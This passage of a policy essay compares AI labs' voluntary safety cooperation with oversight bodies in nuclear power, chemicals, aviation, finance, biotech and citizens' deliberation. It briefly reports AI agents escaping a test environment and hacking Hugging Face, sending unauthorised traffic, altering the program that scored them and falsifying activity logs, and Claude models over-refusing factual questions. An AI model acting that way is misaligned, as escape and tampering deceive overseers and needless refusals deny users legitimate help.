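4. A deeper agreement offers more to a member who cheats while the others comply, so it needs a larger penalty.
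5. A perfect record on shallow agreements is therefore no evidence that members would keep a deep one without enforcement.

Suppose a lab that breaks a promise loses only goodwill, worth 2. It will keep a promise to share known attacks if breaking it would gain only 0.5. A committee could truthfully report that the lab kept fifty such promises, but the lab would still break a promise to delay a release if breaking it would gain 10.

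The objection is weaker in a stag hunt, where a lab that trusts its rival to be careful has no wish to race. A record of kept promises may be enough for the labs to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, an easy first project helps only if it changes the payoffs. It could do this by training inspectors who later catch cheating, or by giving labs a benefit that the committee can take away.

### How can we tell a stepping stone from a substitute?

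An easy project could even make harder cooperation less likely. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less willing to support the tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy plans by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Lab executives already know how little a joint project does, but legislators may not. A committee could reduce this danger by publishing what its first project does not address.

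The effect of a neutral project is easiest to see when someone later proposes a measure that requires members to give something up. If the project was a stepping stone to harder cooperation, its members should accept the measure sooner than similar labs that stayed out. If it was a substitute, they will cite the project as a reason to refuse, or offer another undemanding project instead. Acceptance that follows a scandal or a threat of legislation is weaker evidence of a stepping stone, since the labs might have accepted the measure anyway.

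### What have the AI projects led to?

| Project | Who gains | Who bears the cost | Anything harder since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's information sharing (2025) | All members | Labs that admit flaws, slightly | Joint work against model copying, which protects profits |
| The Forum's safety fund (2023) | Researchers, and the labs' reputations | Labs and donors, very little | No clear sign |
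| OpenAI and Anthropic's mutual tests (2025) | Both labs and their users | Both labs, through embarrassment | Talks on a binding agreement |
| Musk's plan for mutual tests (2026) | The public, and labs that are behind | The lab with the best unreleased model | Not adopted |
| The Ditchley Foundation's principles (2026) | Every company that endorses them | No one yet | Too early to say |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, attempts to attack them, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that defining the scope took a year and that sharing is voluntary. Members have since exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress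 Update*. Outsiders can't check how much the labs hold back. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so the commenter couldn't tell how it would be enforced.

The labs found a new use for this channel. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who train imitations on their models' answers. This resembles Haas's spillover, but the members benefit financially. US officials reportedly estimate that such copying costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year. Stopping it has some safety value, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it requires little sacrifice from the labs. In May 2026, fourteen months after the signing,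 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer protections and incentives for sharing.

The Forum's director presented the sharing mechanism as an achievement when he testified to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). That alone isn't substitution, but it would become substitution if the Forum argued that the mechanism made mandatory reporting unnecessary.

The planned Standards Authority is the best candidate for harder cooperation that grew out of the Forum, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped to found both. By mid-September 2026, the three had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The labs were also under pressure, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But the incident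 can't be the whole explanation, since Hassabis had proposed the Authority about a week before that disclosure. Forum membership also doesn't neatly predict who supports a slowdown, since Meta opposed one despite being a member and xAI endorsed it from outside the Forum.

The Forum's safety fund required even less of its members. It began with about $10 million from the founding companies and charitable donors, less than a ten-thousandth of the $131 billion that Anthropic alone now has on hand. The research it funds may be useful, but a contribution that small is almost no evidence of whether a lab would accept an expensive rule.

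OpenAI and Anthropic took a slightly bigger risk in the summer of 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found some OpenAI models too willing to help with harmful requests, and OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions. The tests gave both labs a useful outside check but also caused them some embarrassment.

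The two companies then discussed a firmer arrangement before OpenAI's hacking incidents, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models without keeping the data. Neither company has announced a completed agreement. Among the AI projects, this is the best evidence that an easy start can lead to further cooperation without a scandal, but the agreement would have made the commitment firmer while leaving access much the same.

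ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to give outsiders much more access, letting four independent evaluators see source code, training data and some unreleased models. OpenAI linked the agreement to its commitments under the White House accord, and it came after months of criticism over the hacking incidents. Nothing suggests that the mutual tests caused it.

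Musk has proposed a version of mutual testing that starts with an easy step. In July he suggested that leading labs hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and review each other's major models before release, according to CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that by September he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to take part, but said his rivals hadn't agreed.

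The calls could be a neutral project, but the reviews would not be, because a leading lab would have to show its best unreleased model to competitors, while a lab that was behind would have less to reveal and more to learn. Closer cooperation also carries legal risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company over an alleged agreement to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence.

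The newest candidate is a set of ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes relations between the United States and Europe, published on 4 December 2026. They came out of a meeting that King Charles convened at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch, according to the Associated Press. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) reports that governments, universities and civil society groups also helped to draft them. One principle is that developers should rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and another is that humans should remain responsible for decisions such as whether to kill or imprison someone. The principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

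Companies can endorse these principles without accepting any particular test, deadline or penalty. According to CNA, the signatories of the White House accord had agreed the day before the launch to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. These promises are also voluntary, but anyone can check whether the companies meet the deadlines.

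James Arroyo, the foundation's director, called the principles "the beginning not the end" (LBC, *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*). A test may come in November 2027, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes world leaders will ratify an AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester. The companies could then support a binding rule on testing dangerous capabilities, or say that the principles make one unnecessary.

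### A first project that can get harder

The experiments suggest starting with a small version of the hard project. Labs could begin by letting an independent tester run the same tests on each lab's released models. They could then give the tester access a week before each release, and later 30 days before. Each step would burden the labs slightly more and give the tester experience needed for the next. Because the tester would be independent, labs would not have to show unreleased models to rivals.

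Members should agree at the start on dates for all the steps. Otherwise a lab could stay at the first step for years without breaking a promise. Dates won't stop a lab from behaving well at first and then cheating once the stakes are high enough to make it worthwhile, so the committee's inspections and penalties have to grow along with the project.

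## What do oversight bodies in other dangerous industries show?

American nuclear companies inspect each other's reactors, while American chemical companies graded themselves for years. Each arrangement followed an accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation, but only the nuclear one seems to have worked well. Four other US bodies are also useful comparisons: an expert committee on reactors, an aviation safety team, a self-regulatory organisation for stockbrokers, and a committee on genetic engineering.

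### Nuclear companies that inspect each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 hurt every American company with a reactor. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US company that runs a commercial reactor is a member, and the members fund INPO and control its board.

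The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) filled a gap, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had left the management of plants largely to their owners, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. INPO can't fine a company or close a reactor, but about every two years, its staff and engineers from other utilities spend roughly two weeks at a plant and rate it from 1 (the best) to 5.

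In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success. Part of its influence comes from embarrassment. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president shows chief executives INPO's ratings of every company's plants. An executive with a bad rating has to sit among people whose own businesses could suffer from an accident at that executive's plants.

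Insurance gives reactor owners a financial reason to care about safety at each other's reactors as well as their own. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. If an accident costs more than the operator's own liability cover, the other reactor owners must also contribute, through what the NRC calls retrospective premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with the threat of punishment. INPO normally keeps its reports confidential, but King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it twice revealed its assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

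INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the NRC closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The case supports Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Embarrassment may be enough to change most companies, but not one that can tolerate a bad reputation among its peers. People in the industry tend to play down the regulator's part. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), for example, credits INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and harsh but private reviews, rather than to federal authority.

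It is harder to measure how much safer INPO made reactors. Claims Journal reports that reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. But this measures output, which a company can also raise by postponing repairs. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram attributed a 10 per cent rise in reactors' output to deregulation and mergers, which had nothing to do with INPO.

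No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but that is weaker evidence that oversight works than it sounds. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. If each reactor had a 1 in 4,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would still be about a one in three chance of seeing none. There has also been at least one near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO, the industry's oversight body, nor the NRC, the federal regulator, had caught it.

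INPO's approach may not transfer well to AI because its members barely competed with each other. In 1979 most utilities sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by regulators, so an engineer who visited another company's plant was no commercial threat. Many reactors later moved into competitive markets, and Catherine Hausman (2014) found no sign that their safety got worse. Still, an AI lab may well lose customers to a rival with a better model, which doesn't happen to a reactor owner when a rival's reactor runs better.

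Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear costs, criticizes INPO as a monopoly that the big utilities control and that has no reason to weigh safety against cost. An AI oversight body run by the largest labs could similarly impose paperwork that only they could afford.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required all its members (about 180 companies in the late 1990s) to take part.

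Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices, but members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association's board consisted of chemical executives. When King and Lenox studied the programme, the board had never used its power to expel a member for failing to meet the requirements. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Government agencies enforced pollution laws but not the programme.

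King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. The method had three steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, then scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.
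3. They compared how fast members' and non-members' scores improved after 1990, allowing for differences such as company size and how polluting each company already was.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and their scores then improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the typical spread in annual improvement. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, points out that few plants changed their membership, so this second test relied on few cases. The safest conclusion is that the programme showed no sign of reducing members' pollution, and there is weaker evidence that members did worse than non-members.

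The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the comparison with non-members shows that Responsible Care probably didn't cause the fall. Without that comparison, a trade association could easily have credited the programme. The American Chemistry Council's *Protecting the Environment* reports that members cut emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent between 2017 and 2023, but doesn't compare them with non-members.

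A later study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Companies that choose to join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect pollution. To allow for this, the researchers predicted a company's membership partly from the characteristics of its other plants, which should have little direct effect on pollution at the plant in question. Membership may have raised pollution because the programme's good name shielded members from pressure to clean up.

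From 2005, members had to get certified by an outside body. This should have helped if self-assessment was the main problem, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system, not whether it polluted less.

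The evidence on accidents is more mixed, since another study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme itself reduced them. Companies may have followed the safety advice out of self-interest, because an explosion can destroy their own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

Responsible Care resembles the safety policies of AI labs, because the labs also choose their own thresholds and mostly judge their own compliance. There are only a handful of frontier labs, which makes a laggard easier to spot. But there is no public data on them comparable to the pollution data King and Lenox used, so outsiders might never find out that an AI programme had failed.

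### A reactor committee that Congress protected

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards consists of up to 15 experts, whom the NRC appoints for four-year terms. By law, it must review applications to build and run reactors and publish its advice. It can't refuse a licence, and the NRC is free to disagree with it.

Congress gave the committee these protections in 1957. The year before, an earlier version of the committee had doubted the safety of a new type of reactor planned near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, approved construction anyway and tried to keep the committee's report private. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, without harming the public.

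No one has measured how many accidents the committee has prevented, which would be hard because the NRC's own staff review the same reactors. The clearest benefit is that a regulator can no longer hide the experts' doubts. But the law protects the committee's existence better than its resources. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires.

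An AI committee could copy the duty to publish advice fairly easily. The licensing system, which forces a company to submit its design and wait for an answer, would be harder to copy. A review of several months delays a reactor relatively little, because reactors take years to build, but it could take up most of an AI model's time as a leading product.

### An aviation team that uses everyone's data

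The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together airlines, aircraft makers, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, and government agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It formed in the late 1990s, after a presidential commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Its members study accidents and near misses, agree on the most useful remedies and carry them out voluntarily. The team can't compel anyone to adopt a remedy, but the FAA can turn one into a rule.

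The team is associated with an 83 per cent fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008, but the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work. For example, engineers had already developed systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into a mountain before the team existed. The team promoted these systems, but the FAA also required airlines to install them.

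Flying was also getting safer everywhere. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. If US risk had only followed this trend, it would have fallen to 50 per cent of its starting level, instead of 17 per cent. The team and everything else particular to the United States in those years would then account for a further cut of about two thirds. This estimate is shaky because it depends on a small number of crashes.

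Sharing data doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data on 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years.

Aviation has an agreed measure of safety, fatal crashes per flight, and airlines have long treated safety as something they don't compete on. AI lacks both advantages, but AI labs could still study near misses as the team does, and the incidents of 2026 give them plenty of material.

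### A brokers' regulator with the law behind it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for the planned AI standards authority, oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board. Brokerage firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, so the largest can't fill every elected seat.

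FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or suspend brokers or bar them from the industry. Much of its power comes from the law, which requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought that letting a private body put a company out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional. An AI body that could shut a lab out of the market might face the same challenge.

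Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's records to study misconduct by financial advisers. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of it. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of that group found work in the industry again within a year. Nobody knows how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, so these figures don't show that regulation has failed. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' records.

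FINRA mostly deals with familiar wrongs, such as selling unsuitable investments. It has thousands of cases to learn from and can order firms to repay the victims. An AI body may have to judge dangers that no one has seen before, and repayment won't help if a model contributes to a pandemic.

### A DNA committee that grew less strict

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. Its members were at first scientists, but after a 1978 reform about a third of the 25 members came from fields such as law and ethics or represented the public.

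The committee advised the head of NIH, who issued safety rules in 1976. Each institution needed its own biosafety committee and could lose its grants if it broke the rules. This threat worked well on universities, while companies without NIH money followed the rules voluntarily. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA in Italy and Israel without his university's permission. NIH couldn't stop treatment abroad, but it ended some of his grants.

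No known epidemic has come from this research. The committee may have helped, but the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than feared, and NIH relaxed the rules as evidence built up. The committee's later oversight of gene therapy was less reassuring. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a 1999 trial, NIH learned that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events in trials using the same kind of virus. In 2019 NIH stopped using the committee to review individual gene therapy trials and gave it a new name and a broader advisory role.

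AI committees could likewise start with strict rules and relax them as evidence builds up. But frontier labs don't depend on government grants, so a government would need something else to withhold. The biologists could also test their fears on weakened bacteria, but it may be hard to find out safely what a highly capable AI would do with more freedom.

### Which features go with success?

| Body | Who checks members' work? | Who can punish them? | Did it make people safer? |
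|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its staff and engineers from other utilities | The NRC | Probably, but there is no comparison group |
| Responsible Care | Members themselves, then outside certifiers | In practice, no one | Not through less pollution; mixed evidence on accidents |
| Reactor committee | The committee and the NRC's staff | The NRC | No one has measured it |
| Aviation team | The FAA, with data from airlines | The FAA | Probably, along with other causes |
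| FINRA | Its own examiners | FINRA and the SEC | Unknown |
| DNA committee | Local biosafety committees | NIH, by withdrawing grants | Unclear, as the danger was smaller than feared |

INPO and the aviation team have the best claims to success. In both cases, people with technical knowledge see what happens inside companies, a government agency can act if a company won't, and one company's accident hurts the rest. Chemical companies also suffered from each other's accidents, but Responsible Care had no inspectors or enforcer when King and Lenox studied it. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* draws similar lessons from King's research, which emphasises outside pressure and impartial checks.

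Surprisingly, having an independent majority isn't associated with success in these cases. INPO's board consists of industry executives, and companies play a large part in the aviation team. But in both cases, an outside regulator provides independence. An AI body without a regulator behind it would need independent members much more.

Six chosen cases can't show which of these features causes success. If someone compared the bodies on 20 features that were each present or absent at random and had no effect, there would still be a 27 per cent chance that at least one feature matched success and failure perfectly across all six. The cases are also famous and mostly long-lived, so they leave out bodies that collapsed early. And regulators may find it easiest to back bodies in industries that were already easy to oversee, in which case a reader could attribute success to the backing when it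 was due to the industry.

### Do fifty older mechanisms settle the matter?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects fifty older ways to control powerful people and organisations, from football referees to bank stress tests. Fourteen illustrate only the question of who inside an organisation can say no, 13 only who outside checks its decisions, and 10 only what happens when building outpaces checking. Another eight bear on the paper's whole argument, and five are about openness to the public.

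They claim that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. If so, a lab could start alone by publishing who has the power to stop a release.

The coding is too weak to support this claim. The paper gives no written rules for assigning labels and doesn't report whether a second person would have assigned the same ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate their argument, so it is unsurprising that every entry fits. The table doesn't record how each mechanism began, so readers can't check the claim without researching the history themselves. Some entries appear to contradict the claim. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, and many countries negotiated the Basel III banking rules. INPO, Responsible Care and the aviation team also began as joint efforts.

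Rosenbacke and colleagues call the examples illustrative and say they aren't evidence that the arrangements would transfer to AI. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Their advice to publish who can stop a release may still be good, since it would be a small burden for a lab, but the number fifty adds little support for it.

The paper's examples of failure are more useful. Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but they never used their strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A regulator that backs an AI committee will therefore add little if labs don't expect it to act.

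### Where does AI differ?

INPO's method is hard for AI labs to copy because they compete directly and can't safely show their unreleased models to each other's engineers. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem, but they would have less recent experience building such models.

AI also changes faster than older technologies. INPO can inspect a reactor every two years because the reactor will have changed little between visits, but a lab may release several models in that time. Even people inside a lab can fall behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

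The lack of an agreed measure of safety may be a bigger obstacle. Regulators can count crashes or pounds of arsenic, while a lab's test results depend on which tests it runs and how. Unlike a reactor, an AI model may also recognize that it is being tested. During OpenAI's evaluations, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. An AI committee would therefore need evidence that the model can't tamper with. Even then, it could confirm that a lab had followed good procedures without knowing whether the model was safe.

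Finally, AI's hazards cross borders easily. Someone can copy a model's weights abroad in hours to avoid a regulator, which isn't possible with a reactor. Live Science also points out that model weights are easier to hide than nuclear facilities.

The nuclear industry extended peer review across borders. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends teams to inspect members' plants. But no global regulator backs it, and the owner of Japan's Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami caused three of the plant's reactors to melt down in 2011. At the time, the association's reviews focused on how companies ran their plants, not on whether the design could survive such a wave.

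## What can be learned from citizens' assemblies and other deliberative bodies?

Members of a deliberative body hear balanced evidence, discuss it with a moderator's help, and are free to change their minds, whereas members of a bargaining committee arrive with positions and then exchange concessions. Organisers of deliberative bodies often choose members by lottery, so that nobody attends on behalf of an employer.

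The difference matters when labs disagree about how dangerous AI is. In the racing experiment described earlier, mutual safety is better for both players only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent. If a lab puts the risk at 5 per cent, a bargaining committee has to offer it something in return for slowing down. If good evidence instead persuades the lab that the risk is 15 per cent, it will want both labs to slow down even without such an offer, though it may still be tempted to cheat.

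### How a citizens' assembly and a deliberative poll work

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 is the best-known example of its kind. It dealt with abortion as follows:

1. Parliament asked it to consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion.
2. A polling company recruited 99 citizens who matched the population in age, sex, social class and region. A Supreme Court judge chaired the assembly.
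3. Over five weekends, members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and questioned them.
4. They discussed what they had heard in small groups with facilitators.
5. They voted by secret ballot on recommendations, which went to parliament.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe one that took place in Dallas in September 2019:

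1. Researchers surveyed a random sample of 526 American voters, plus a control group of 844 who would not attend.
2. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing papers, which gave arguments for and against 47 policy proposals.
3. Over a long weekend, participants discussed the proposals in groups of about 13. Moderators brought up both sides' arguments and hid their own opinions.
4. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with each other.
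5. Participants and the control group answered the same questions again, in confidence.

Unlike an assembly, a deliberative poll doesn't ask participants to reach a joint decision, so they are under less pressure to go along with the majority. Discussion seems to be essential for changing opinions. In earlier polls that tested the effects of information and discussion separately, people who only received information hardly changed their opinions.

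### What did Irish governments do with the advice?

| Topic | What members recommended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage (2013) | 79% voted to allow it | Voters approved it in 2015, with 62% in favour |
| Abortion (2017) | 64% voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons | Voters removed the ban in 2018, with 66% in favour |
| Climate change (2017) | 89% voted to tax greenhouse gases from farming | The government did not introduce the tax |
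| Care in the family (2021) | A constitutional duty on the state to support carers | The government proposed weaker wording, and 74% of voters rejected it in 2024 |

The marriage recommendation came from an earlier convention, a third of whose members were politicians. In every case the government decided what to do with the advice. It acted on two divisive social questions, where an assembly's support gave politicians some protection from criticism, but declined to tax farmers. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–2020 climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. A lab's managers would be under less pressure to follow such advice than these governments were, because the public can't vote managers out.

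### When does discussion make people more extreme?

In the Dallas experiment, 26 of the 47 proposals divided Republicans and Democrats sharply at the start. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the table shows the gap between the two parties' average ratings for five of them.

| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before they can apply to live in the US | 4.67 | 2.88 |
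| Let people who came illegally as children stay | 4.10 | 3.14 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 5.21 | 4.52 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.59 | 4.98 |

The control group's opinions barely changed. Most of the gaps in the table narrowed, and the increase for the Green New Deal was small enough to be chance. On refugee admissions, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap shrank because Republicans moved further. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 per cent.

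Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, got the opposite result. They had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, with separate groups for residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Members of a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they may also want their views to be as strong as the other members'.

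Unlike Fishkin's groups, the Colorado groups contained people of similar views, had no panels of opposing experts, and tried to reach a consensus. Sunstein (2000) had earlier attributed the lack of polarisation in Fishkin's groups to their unusual setting, in which participants receive material on each issue. A Finnish experiment by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) helps separate the causes. The researchers gave like-minded groups balanced information, moderators and rules for discussion, and found that people opposed to immigration became more tolerant even among others who shared their view. Good procedure may therefore partly make up for a lack of diverse views.

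Even a diverse group can drift in one direction if one side's arguments are easier to make. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries for *Deliberating About Dollars* and found that juries awarded more money than their median member had favoured before the discussion. They attribute this to a rhetorical advantage for those arguing for higher awards. An AI panel might similarly drift towards caution if a vivid story about a disaster moves people more than a list of small benefits.

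### How scientists and governments agree on climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mixes deliberation with bargaining. Scientists write its full reports, then meet with government delegates, who must approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists can refuse any wording that the full report doesn't support.

This process can remove useful information. At a 2014 session in Berlin, governments took out figures that grouped countries by income to show whose emissions were growing. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject by cutting whatever made any government uncomfortable. The full report kept the deleted material.

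Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the approved versions and reached a more favorable conclusion. Summaries tended to grow during approval as governments asked for clarification, and the process gave governments joint ownership of the findings. Some of these researchers had helped run the IPCC's work, so they knew the process well but had a stake in its reputation. Their point about joint ownership is still plausible, since a government can't easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegate approved.

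An AI committee could have independent experts write an annual report on risks and ask the labs to approve only the summary. The labs would probably delete comparisons between their safety records, as governments deleted the comparisons between countries. The experts should therefore be free to publish the full report even if the labs object. This method would not suit decisions about releases, because any lab could block a decision.

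### Has public deliberation on AI bound a company?

Three companies tried public consultation in 2023. Meta held a forum on generative AI with Stanford, where participants discussed what principles should guide chatbots in giving advice and interacting with people, according to Democracy Technologies. OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained an experimental model on them. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one that followed Anthropic's own principles. These participants voted on each other's statements online, so they deliberated much less than assembly members do.

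Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's programme, says the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support. Anthropic's exercise had a small effect on Claude 3. In 2024 the company added a principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the "constitution" it used to train the model. But Anthropic chose which principle to use. Landemore says a small internal team wrote the January 2026 constitution with help from outside experts and Claude, but without public input.

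OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others after an internal review. Participants worked alone and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them, so this was closer to a detailed survey than to deliberation.

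In November 2025, Stanford, with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, held a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to this if users had to approve the final action. Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* mentions any promise to act on the results. Stanford planned another round for 2026 with more companies.

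Public authorities have made equally loose promises. About 150 randomly chosen EU citizens spent three months discussing topics that included AI, then gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. The Commission said these would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

None of these exercises appears to have bound a company. A lab could give such an exercise more weight by promising in advance to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date, as Meta must do for recommendations from its Oversight Board.

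### A citizens' panel that sets the agenda

A panel chosen by lottery could list the issues that an oversight committee must take up each year. This would limit the chair's power over the agenda, and the panel wouldn't need to see any unreleased models. Rose (2026), who used to work on Meta's forums, suggests a similar division of labour in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, with the public defining values and priorities and experts working out how to implement them.

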